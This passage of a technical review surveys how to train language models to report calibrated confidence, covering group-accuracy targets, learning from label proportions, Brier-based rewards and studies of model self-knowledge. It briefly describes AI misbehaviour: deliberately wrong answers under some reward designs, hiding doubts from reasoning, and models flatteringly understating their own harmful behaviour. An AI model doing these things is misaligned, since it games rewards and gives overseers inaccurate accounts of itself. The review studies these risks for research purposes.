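Some of the gain from reasoning groups may come from giving the correction program more information. The starting confidences apparently didn't use the reasoning traces. Fedorova and colleagues mention that the judge producing these confidences could read the traces, but they preferred groups because grouping keeps the confidences calibrated within topics. A model that states its confidence after reasoning can already use its trace, so a trained self-report might achieve part of the same gain without groups.

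### From corrected confidences to training targets

Detommaso, Manggala, Fedorova and their colleagues all left the answering model unchanged, so their experiments don't test whether corrected confidences make good training targets. Lin and colleagues did train GPT-3 on group accuracies, and APRICOT trained a second model on them, but neither adjusted the targets to fit several overlapping groups. *Uncertainty Distillation* also trained models on confidence scores, but only after plain calibration.

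Fedorova and colleagues deliberately avoid training on the corrected scores. A model rewarded for high scores might learn to leave doubts out of its reasoning, and the groups would lose their value. The risk should be smaller if the trainer keeps the reasoning and answer fixed and trains only the number that follows, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3's answers.

A trained model would also have to recognise the relevant differences between answers by itself, whereas the correction program gets each answer's groups from a clustering algorithm or an annotator. If the model learns the targets only roughly, it could easily miss corrections of about 6 points, but it is more likely to learn corrections of 20 points. A trainer could test this by training one copy of the model on confidences calibrated without groups and another on group-corrected ones, then comparing their Brier scores on new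 questions.

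## Must every example in a group get the same target?

A trainer who knows a group's accuracy doesn't have to make it the target for every example. The trainer can instead use a loss function that compares the model's average confidence across the group with the group's accuracy, so the model can still have high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones. If individual answers have grades, the trainer can also train on those and ignore the group.

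### Three losses on one group

Let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence on question $x$, and take all averages over one group $T$ with accuracy $p_T$. With squared error, the three losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{shared}} &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[(c(x)-p_T)^2\bigr]\\
L_{\text{grade}} &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[(c(x)-Y)^2\bigr]\\
L_{\text{average}} &= \bigl(\mathbb{E}[c(x)]-p_T\bigr)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The first uses a shared target, the second uses each answer's own grade, and the third is the *group-average loss*, which depends on the confidences only through their mean.

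The earlier example mixes equal numbers of easy questions (item probability 0.9) and hard ones (0.3), so the group accuracy is 60%. If the easy questions are short and the hard ones long, four ways of assigning confidence give the expected losses in the table.

| Confidence on short / long questions | Shared target | Own grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% / 30% (correct) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
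| 30% / 90% (reversed) | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 100% / 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Under the shared target, the model does best to state 60% on everything. The correct confidences cost 0.09, exactly as much as the reversed ones. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, explain where this cost comes from. They show that the shared-target loss is the group-average loss plus a penalty for differences within the group:

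$$L_{\text{shared}} = L_{\text{average}} + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(c(x) \mid x \in T\bigr)$$

The penalty doesn't depend on the grades, so a trainer who uses a shared target adds a preference for uniform confidences, whether or not the questions are equally hard.

Training on each answer's own grade gives the correct confidences the lowest loss, because noise in the grades averages out over enough answers.

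The group-average loss is zero in all four rows, so it doesn't favor the correct confidences over the others. The model's final confidences therefore depend on its initial ones. If each confidence can move freely, gradient descent on this loss shifts them all by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them. For example, a model that starts at 95% on short questions and 55% on long ones would end at 80% and 40%.

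### Recovering the differences from several totals

A second group can break the tie. Suppose 80% of the questions in group A are short, compared with 20% in group B, and the model scores 78% on A and 42% on B. If $s$ is its accuracy on short questions and $l$ its accuracy on long ones,

$$0.8s + 0.2l = 0.78, \qquad 0.2s + 0.8l = 0.42.$$

The only solution is $s = 0.9$ and $l = 0.3$. So if the model's confidence depends only on length, the group-average loss over both groups now has a single minimum, at the correct confidences. The reversed confidences would average 42% on A and 78% on B, each off by 36 points.

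Training on shared targets doesn't recover these numbers, even with unlimited data. If the groups are equally large, 80% of the short questions have a target of 78% and the rest have a target of 42%, so the model learns to output their average, 71%. For long questions it learns to output 49%. Short questions still get higher confidence, but the gap shrinks from 60 points to 22. If the model can also detect which group a question belongs to, it gets a lower loss by ignoring length and outputting 78% for all of A and 42% for all of B.

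Machine learning researchers call this kind of problem *learning from label proportions*. It also arises in advertising, where an advertiser may learn what share of a set of users installed an app but, for privacy reasons, not which ones.

#### The ecological fallacy

Solving the two equations requires an assumption, that a short question is equally likely to get a right answer in either group. The totals can't confirm this. Suppose the true accuracies are as follows:

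| | Short questions | Long questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (80% short) | 75% | 90% | 78% |
| Group B (20% short) | 30% | 45% | 42% |

The totals are the same as before, but short questions are now 15 points harder than long ones within each group. Group A is an easier subject that also has more short questions. A trainer who solved the equations would still conclude that short questions are 60 points easier.

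Drawing conclusions about individuals from relationships between groups in this way is known as the *ecological fallacy*. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 US census. Across the 48 states, those with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.53. Among individuals, the correlation was about +0.12. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate, but they had tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

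A trainer could catch the mistake with a small number of individual grades. With 50 short and 50 long answers from group A, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 7 points, while the gaps predicted by the two explanations differ by 75 points. A trainer who has only totals can't run this check and has to argue from what the groups are.

According to Javanmard and colleagues, a method that Quadrianto and colleagues proposed in 2008 requires that an example's features don't depend on its group once we know its label. For confidence targets, this means that right answers must have the same mix of features in every group, and so must wrong answers. The example with accuracies of 90% and 30% violates this requirement, because 92% of the right answers in group A are to short questions, compared with only 43% in group B. So a method can fail even when another method, based on a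 different assumption, would have recovered the right numbers.

#### Groups formed at random

The fallacy can't arise if someone forms the groups by lot, because group membership then carries no information about difficulty. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (2023) studies this case, with groups of $k$ examples drawn independently. Let $\alpha$ be the share correct in a group and $p$ the overall accuracy. One can then replace the shared target with

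$$k\alpha - (k-1)p,$$

which equals the item probability on average over all the groups a question could have landed in. Suppose $p$ is 60% and the groups have ten members. A group with seven right answers gives each member a target of 160%, and one with five right gives −40%. These are absurd as confidences, but a model that fits them with squared error over many groups learns the correct values, while the shared targets of 70% and 50% would teach it to say roughly 60% everywhere.

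The drawback is that group totals are noisy. In random groups of 100 drawn from the easy and hard questions above, a group's accuracy varies by about 3 points because of chance differences in the mix and by about 4 because of luck in the answers. Larger groups reduce both by the same factor, so a total from 1,000 answers provides no more information about the gap between short and long questions than a total from ten. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) gives an estimator for a wide class of losses whose variance doesn't depend on group size, so $m$ totals can be roughly as informative as $m$ individual labels. If an evaluator graded 10,000 answers and released them as 100 random totals, about 99% of the information about individual questions would be lost.

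Groups with deliberately different mixes of short and long questions are far more efficient. With 100 questions each in groups A and B, the estimated gap between short and long questions would have a standard error of 9 points, compared with 5.5 points if the trainer could see all 200 grades. But such groups bring back the risk of the ecological fallacy.

*On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) proves that the number of groups needed to predict group totals well grows only mildly with group size, and that under some conditions a model with low error on totals must also have low error on individual labels. The conditions matter a lot, because the reversed confidences fit the group at 60% perfectly but are wrong for individual examples.

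#### When the shared target still predicts better

Javanmard and colleagues compared the shared-target and group-average losses in linear regression with random groups. The group-average loss has no systematic error, but the fitted model varies more from one training set to another than it does with the shared target. By their formulas, with groups of ten and 20 examples per feature, the shared target misses about 81% of the variation that a perfect model would predict. It is still the better choice when the variance of the predictable pattern is less than about 1.2 times the variance of the noise. With 100 examples per feature, that threshold drops to 0.14, so more data favours the group-average loss.

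They also trained neural networks to predict Boston house prices from group averages, using a loss with an adjustable penalty on differences between predictions within a group. With groups of 80 homes, a penalty of zero worked best, which leaves only the group-average loss. With groups of 240, the full penalty worked best, which is equivalent to giving every home in a group the same target. Group sizes in between did best with intermediate penalties. The dataset has only 506 homes, so groups of 240 leave at most two averages to learn from, and it isn't surprising that the network then did best when its predictions stayed close to the average.

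### Training on individual grades

With one grade per answer, the trainer can avoid shared targets, for example by fine-tuning the model to write "100%" after its right answers and "0%" after its wrong ones. But ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce labels in proportion to how often they occur. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model would learn to write "100%" 70% of the time and "0%" the rest of the time, but never "70%".

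*ConfTuner* fixes this with a *tokenized Brier score*. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model writes $i$% as its confidence. The loss for an answer with grade $Y$ is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(Y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

which is the Brier score the model would get on average if it stated its confidence many times. For the answer with a 70% chance of being right, mixing "100%" and "0%" has an expected loss of 0.42, while always writing "70%" has a loss of 0.21. The paper proves that the loss is lowest when the model always writes the percentage closest to the item probability. No group average or repeated sampling is necessary.

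In the experiments, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows the mean ECE over HotpotQA and four other datasets. SaySelf is an earlier method that uses agreement between repeated answers as its target.

| Model | Before training | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.249 | 0.108 |
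| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.406 | 0.188 |

Individual grades clearly did better than agreement here. But Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA itself was still 0.42 after training, so a loss with the right minimum doesn't guarantee a model gets near it. The baselines also don't include accuracy over similar questions, the kind of target the paper criticises as unrealistic.

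#### Rewards for answers and confidence together

Developers now train most reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, which has the model attempt problems and makes high-reward attempts more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. This reward tends to make models overconfident. When Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

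Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward, a method they call RLCR:

$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2$$

If the chosen answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, an answer that is 60% likely to be right would earn at most −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which also rewards honest probabilities, doesn't work either. Any answer less than about 65% likely to be right would then have a negative expected reward even with an honest confidence, so the model could again do better by being wrong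 on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for any score that limits the penalty for a confident mistake, as long as the reward for a right answer is large enough.

"Beyond Binary Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. Compared with the standard reward, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other datasets, it lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is a big improvement but still poor calibration. After training on mathematics, RLCR and a separate classifier trained on the same kind of grades both had an ECE of 0.10 on similar problems, and the classifier had the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.17).

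Later tests found a loss of accuracy that the theorem doesn't predict. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with each reward. RLCR was less accurate than the standard reward by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 7.4 for a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On other subjects, RLCR's ECE was between 0.20 and 0.28. Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning and penalises high values when the answer is wrong. This method recovered part or most of the lost accuracy and lowered ECE on other subjects to between 0.16 and 0.19.

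Ma and colleagues attribute the accuracy cost to a conflict within training. When a model is overconfident, updates that raise accuracy tend to worsen calibration, and vice versa. They therefore score the answer and the confidence separately and apply each score only to its own part of the text. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, this gave 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 when the two scores were merged.

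#### Confidences that never vary

Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can only reward confidences the model actually states. Before this training, the three models studied in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The paper proves that the update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it, so rare values get very small updates. After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper's solution is to first fine-tune the model on examples whose targets are spread evenly over the whole range.

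*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, one for high and one for low, instead of having the model state a number. If a model's stated confidence for the same answer varies at random with variance $v$, that variation adds exactly $v$ to its expected squared error. Using the token probabilities removes this randomness and lets the trainer adjust the confidence directly by gradient descent, much as ConfTuner does by summing over all the percentages.

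### Targets from repeated answers

With many samples per question, the trainer can estimate each question's item probability and use that as the target. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, did this for 8,000 trivia questions with Llama 2 chat models. In their examples, the model answers each question ten times. They tried several ways of turning the share correct into training data:

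- In the Absolute method, the model learns to answer if the share correct reaches a threshold, and to say it doesn't know otherwise.
- The Confidence method uses the same threshold but adds a statement to the answers, such as "I'm about 90% confident" for nine right out of ten.
- The Multisample method uses all ten attempts separately. Nine right answers and one wrong one become nine examples of answering and one of admitting ignorance.

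The Confidence method gives the model an averaged target, while Multisample gives it ten individual outcomes, so the averaging happens during training. The Confidence method attaches numbers only to questions above the threshold, so its training data has no examples of answers given with low confidence.

#### Errors the model repeats

Many methods reduce grading by using agreement among the repeated answers as the target, which gives a high target to any mistake the model keeps repeating. On the trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues, agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5. The confidence the models stated without special training had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, respectively. For models like these, training on agreement could easily make the self-reports worse.

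Recalibrating agreement against graded answers helps only partly. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, measure how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, then use a set of graded answers to convert this spread into a probability of error. If the model is right on 85% of the questions it answers very consistently, all of those questions get a target of 85%. The questions again share a target, but are grouped by consistency instead of topic. The target is right on average, but a question to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time still gets 85%.

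#### Two answers to one question

Even the exact item probability gives every answer to a question the same target, although the model may be able to see that one of its attempts went badly. Several recent methods therefore mix the question's accuracy with the answer's own grade. With $G$ attempts at a question and a share $\bar Y$ of them correct, the target for an attempt with grade $Y$ is

$$t = \gamma Y + (1-\gamma)\bar Y.$$

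Fan and colleagues work out what this teaches. Let $\mu$ be the probability that this particular attempt is right, given everything the model can see in it. Under squared error, the best confidence is

$$\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\,\eta(x), \qquad \lambda = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{G}.$$

Suppose a model's item probability on a problem is 80%, but this attempt contains an obvious gap and has only a 20% chance of being right. With eight attempts and equal weights, $\lambda$ is 0.56 and the model learns to state 46%. If the target is the accuracy on the problem alone, it learns to state 73%. If the target is the attempt's own grade, it learns to state the correct 20%. This is the same penalty as in the group at 60%, on a smaller scale.

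*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* uses the same kind of mixture, with 50 attempts per question, and proves that it preserves the best confidence. The two results are compatible because that proof concerns confidences that depend only on the question. In the paper's training data, 61% of the targets before any rebalancing were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions every time or never. For those questions, all the mixtures give the same target.

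A mixture can do more harm with the wrong loss. Ma and colleagues reward the model for a small absolute difference between confidence and target, which favours the median of the targets instead of the mean. Suppose 70% of the attempts at a question are right and the model can't tell them apart. An equal mixture of the group's accuracy and each attempt's own grade gives a target of 85% for right attempts and 35% for wrong ones. The best confidence is then 85% under absolute error, but 70% under squared error. If the targets were the attempts' own grades alone, the best confidence under absolute error would be 100%.

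#### Before or after the answer

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue that the right target depends on when the model states its confidence. Before it starts reasoning, the model has seen only the question, so its accuracy on that question is a natural target. After it has answered, it can judge the attempt itself, so the natural target is that attempt's grade. They ask the model for both confidences and train each on its own target.

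They also compared three targets for a single confidence stated after the answer, keeping the rest of the training the same. The Brier scores are for a model with 7 billion parameters, then one with 30 billion, both trained on mathematics problems like those in the first row. The last column is for the confidence stated after the answer when the model gives both.

| Test set | Own grade | Question's accuracy | Equal mixture | Both confidences |
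|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.142 / 0.110 | 0.142 / 0.114 | 0.136 / 0.115 | 0.130 / 0.115 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.265 / 0.260 | 0.278 / 0.212 | 0.252 / 0.232 | 0.246 / 0.205 |
| TriviaQA | 0.198 / 0.197 | 0.177 / 0.197 | 0.196 / 0.177 | 0.173 / 0.170 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.399 / 0.268 | 0.311 / 0.295 | 0.382 / 0.193 | 0.163 / 0.214 |

The answer's own grade and the question's accuracy each did better as a target in three of the eight cases and tied in the other two, though in theory the grade should always do better. Asking for both an early and a late confidence gave the best score in six of the eight. To test whether it mattered which target went with which confidence, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, training the early confidence on the grade and the late one on the question's accuracy. The swap raised ECE for both models on all three non-mathematics sets, for instance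 from 0.111 to 0.256 for the larger model on TriviaQA. On mathematics, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped. Each result comes from one selected point in training, so the small differences may not mean much.

### Why averaged targets can win when data are few

Averaging the grades removes noise, but it also removes real differences between the answers. With little data, the noise can be a bigger problem than the loss of those differences.

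The formulas of Javanmard and colleagues give a rough idea of where the balance lies. If a linear model with $d$ adjustable numbers learns from $n$ individual labels whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$, its expected squared error is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/d - 1}.$$

In the group at 60%, $\sigma^2$ is 0.15, and stating 60% on every question has an error of 0.09. With $d = 100$, training on 150 individual grades gives an error of 0.30. This error falls to about 0.09 at 270 grades and 0.017 at 1,000. A language model isn't a linear regression, and it may need far fewer grades because of what it already represents about its own accuracy. But the pattern should be similar, with shared targets giving lower error until there are enough individual grades.

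Averaging over repeated answers to one question is a better way to reduce noise, because it keeps the differences between questions. Grading ten attempts per question cuts the noise variance from 0.15 to 0.015. With 200 questions, the formula then gives an error of 0.015 instead of 0.15. However, spreading the same 2,000 grades over 2,000 questions would give an error of 0.008. A trainer who pays for each grade should therefore prefer new questions to repeats, unless questions are scarce. In reinforcement learning, repeats usually require no extra grading, because training already grades several attempts at each problem.

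Smooth targets produced better calibration than individual grades in an experiment by Jenane and colleagues. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on trivia with smooth targets based on consistency, and another with a Brier reward on individual grades. ECE on new trivia questions was 7.2% with the smooth targets and 15.7% with the grades. On school mathematics, which neither copy had trained on, it was 3.2% and 33.3%. The targets may not explain the whole gap, because only the smooth-target reward used absolute error and ignored misses of less than 5 points. The copy trained on grades was slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 83.4% against 81.5% on trivia. APRICOT's clusters also improved calibration far more than discrimination.

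Ma and colleagues found less benefit from averaging. Mixing a question's accuracy with the answer's own grade gave an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.138 for the grade alone and 0.209 for the question's accuracy alone. The question's accuracy did poorly mainly on harder problems. On MATH-500, where the model got about 90% right, the question's accuracy had the lowest ECE of the three, 0.038. On the 2025 AIME, a competition where the model got under a third right, its ECE was 0.433, compared with 0.141 for the grade alone. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

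## What does each choice teach a model about its own competence?

A model can match its confidence targets for several reasons. Suppose a trainer sets a target of 40% for trivia questions with numerical answers, and the model learns to state 40% confidence on new ones. It may have learned that such questions are hard for language models in general, which any other model could also have learned. It may have learned to check its answers and state lower confidence when a number looks implausible. Or it may have learned something about itself, for example that it recalls dates better than distances. Only the last of these is *self-specific knowledge*, meaning what a model can predict about itself beyond what is true of models in general.

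Good calibration is compatible with all three. The trainer's choice of group limits what the model could learn from the targets:

| Group behind the target | What the targets can teach |
|---|---|
| Questions on one topic | Which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong |
| Repeated answers to one question | How hard that question is for the model |
| Similar questions with similar answers | Also which answers look wrong |
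| Answers with similar prior confidence | How to turn an existing internal signal into a percentage |
| Answers pooled over several models | What most models find hard, and how to check an answer |

All but the last of these use one model's grades, but every model's grades may follow much the same patterns. Lin and colleagues showed that digit counts and similar rules couldn't fully explain GPT-3's confidences, but not whether another model could have learned those confidences. APRICOT's small model was separate from the answering model, yet it learned a good deal about that model from the questions alone.

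### Predicting one's own answers and another model's

A direct test is to train two models on the same grades and see whether each predicts its own correctness better than the other model does. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Generalized Correctness Models* with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, using about 10,000 graded MMLU answers from each model. The predictor saw either the question alone or the question with the answer.

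| Whose answers | Predictor | Question only: accuracy / AUROC | Question and answer: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% / 0.763 | 84.6% / 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% / 0.732 | 84.4% / 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% / 0.747 | 80.7% / 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% / 0.753 | 84.4% / 0.875 |

The ECE was between 0.025 and 0.029 in all eight cases, so the models were about equally well calibrated about themselves and about each other. When the models could see the answer, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%.

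We learn very little from the question-only accuracies, because always predicting "right" would score about as well. The AUROC is more useful. We can compare the average AUROC of the two self-predictions with that of the two cross-predictions, which cancels out differences in strength between the predictors. From the question alone, self-prediction is ahead by about 0.013, and by 0.005 and 0.009 in two pairs of smaller models. These gaps are about the size of the sampling error in a single AUROC.

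With the answer visible, self-prediction does worse than prediction across models, by 0.017 for the large pair and 0.014 for a smaller one. This is probably because a model tends to judge its own wrong answers correct, while a different model may get the question right. In a test without training, Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of four other models' answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, and of its own answers with 0.79.

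Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models together. This version predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's graded answers (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835, ECE 0.021 against 0.035). It had seen eight times as many graded answers, which probably explains part of the gain. But if a model's graded answers mostly reflected traits specific to that model, adding answers from the other seven should have helped little. The pooled version also predicted Phi-3-mini's correctness better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers, although Phi-3-mini was absent from the pooled training data.

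The pooled version transferred less well to new questions than to new models. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered the ECE to 0.031.

The records contain some facts about particular models. The pooled predictor was right 78.9% of the time when given the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that chose it, and 76.3% of the time without the name. A predictor can evidently learn such facts about a model from the records without being that model.

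A model trained to state how much its own samples agree also learns, in part, which problems other models fail. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them. The variety among one model's repeated answers had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with this difficulty, and 0.44 among problems that the model itself got right.

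#### Where models disagree

These averages could hide self-specific knowledge, because models mostly fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for such knowledge by using linear probes to predict whether a model was correct from either its own activations or another model's activations on the same question. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

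Across all questions, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over another model's. On questions where the two models differed, using a model's own activations raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034 for factual recall on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but gave no advantage for mathematics. This makes sense if models memorise different facts but the same proofs are hard for all of them.

The comparison favours self-prediction, though, because on questions where only one model succeeds, any sign in the other model's activations that *it* will succeed is necessarily misleading about the first model's success. The result is decent evidence that activations hold a model-specific signal about factual recall, but it exaggerates how much that signal would help on an ordinary mix of questions.

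### Self-descriptions that fit any model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked the same question about behaviour in general. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. Another, Capability, measured accuracy on each of the 57 MMLU subjects, so a prediction there amounts to a confidence for a topic. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

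| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 | 0.62 |
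| Other models' measured rates, averaged | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking the model about itself. The fifth row, where the other models also saw the exact questions, makes self-knowledge look even worse, but it averages several predictions, which removes noise and gives it an unfair advantage over a single model. In a fairer comparison, which used one model's predictions at a time, the predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

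Giving a model its own measured record didn't change this. Blandfort and Pawar had each small model read the records of all the small models, including its own, and the models predicted themselves no better than they predicted the others. Larger models were no better at self-prediction. The one robust effect of asking in the second person ("how often would *you*...") was a flattering bias, with models understating their harmful behaviour and predicting higher Capability scores for themselves than for AI agents in general.

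#### How much is there to know?

A model can't show self-specific knowledge where models hardly differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the variation as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that the sampling noise allows. For accuracy by subject the share is about 0.04, which means that the other models' average reaches about 98% of the possible correlation. On the most varied evaluations, where models act as agents under a company's policy, the share is about 0.97. So the null result on accuracy by subject is weak evidence about what models could know, and the null results on the agentic tasks would be much stronger if those tasks weren't also harder to predict for other reasons.

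Correlations also ignore differences in overall accuracy. If a model is 20 points less accurate than the others on every subject, its model-specific share is zero by this formula, but using the others' accuracies as its confidence targets would make it overconfident by 20 points. Targets based on its own grades would correct that. The 20-point gap is a fact about the model, but a fairly simple one that any outsider with the grades could also learn.

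A confidence target for a broad topic gives a model little chance to learn what is unusual about itself beyond its general level of competence, because averaging over a whole subject cancels many of the differences between models. Targets for single questions give it more chance to learn this, since the models that Ashuach and colleagues tested still differed about a fifth of the time on single factual questions.

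### Training on rates, deviations and single responses

Models might still acquire self-knowledge if someone trained them on it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned several open models on records of their own behaviour, with three kinds of target:

- **Rates.** The model reads a few example questions of one kind and states how many of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The target is its measured rate.
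- **Deviations.** The examples are the same, but the target is how many more or fewer times it would answer "yes" than a typical model.
- **Single responses.** The model reads one prompt and predicts a property of its own reply, such as the second word.

Rates come closest to being a target that all models share. Deviations remove what all models have in common, leaving each model to learn only what is specific to it.

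Each kind of training improved the skill it targeted. Single-response training raised accuracy on new categories of prompt from 46% to 74% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 34% to 70% for Qwen3-30B. But the correlation between these models' self-descriptions and their measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 and from 0.13 to 0.20, respectively.

After rate training, both models were better at predicting their own tendency to say "yes" on categories of question held out of training. The correlation rose from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B. Both became slightly worse at describing their own accuracy by subject (from −0.13 to −0.28 for DeepSeek and from 0.23 to 0.20 for Gemma).

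Training on deviations had mixed results. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose from 0.00 to 0.64, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.14 to 0.00. Fine-tuning had also made Gemma's behaviour more typical, so the average of other models predicted it better too, by 0.23. That leaves about 0.40 of Gemma's gain that could be self-specific.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the gains stay at the level of grouping used in training. A model that learns rates for groups of questions gets better at estimating rates for similar groups, and a model that learns about single responses gets better at predicting single responses. None of these models was trained on whether its answers were correct, so the evidence about confidence targets is indirect. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3's confidences did carry over to new kinds of arithmetic, though unevenly.

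#### A possible explanation

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis about the mechanism. While a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about its upcoming reply, so training only has to connect that information to the self-report. No single pass through the network contains a rate over many situations, because that rate exists only in how the weights would respond to each one. To teach a model to report such a rate, training can do little more than make it memorise a number for a kind of question, which wouldn't extend to other kinds.

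If this is right, a shared target for a topic would mostly teach a model to memorize a number for each topic, while grades for single answers would teach it to report a signal it already computes. Blandfort and Pawar haven't tested this mechanism, but they propose ways to. One is to show a model all the questions in a group and ask it to predict its overall success rate, then ask about each question separately and average the predictions. The information is the same in both cases, so a clear advantage for the separate predictions would suggest that models have trouble with the averaging.

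### Targets that go stale

Training a model to describe its behaviour also changes the behaviour. Suppose a model gets 60% of history questions right when a trainer sets the targets, but 52% after training. If it has learned its targets perfectly, it will state 60% confidence and be overconfident by 8 points. A drop of this size is realistic, since Gemma 3 4B lost about as much accuracy on TriviaQA in the ten-sample experiment.

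Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour again after fine-tuning to see whether the models' predictions matched their old or new behaviour. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour, which its targets came from, and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Gemma had hardly changed, and its two correlations were almost equal. Llama changed the most, and Blandfort and Pawar write that it partly describes the model it used to be. Their table as printed doesn't support this, since it gives Llama a correlation of 0.93 with its new behaviour and 0.74 with its old behaviour.

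Correlations can also miss the kind of staleness that matters most for confidence. If accuracy drops by 8 points on every topic, the old targets are all 8 points too high, but their correlation with the new accuracies is still 1. To detect the drop, the trainer has to compare the targets with the new accuracies directly, which requires grading fresh answers from the trained model.

A trainer could repeat the cycle of measuring and training until the targets stop changing, but any later change to the model would mean starting again. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem while it runs, because it grades the current model's answers at each step. Targets from a fixed table of group accuracies stay the same even as the model changes.

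### Evidence that models can introspect

Models seem to predict some things about themselves better than other models can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies, such as whether a number would be even or what the second character would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted it with 36.6%, so one model being stronger overall doesn't explain both results. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

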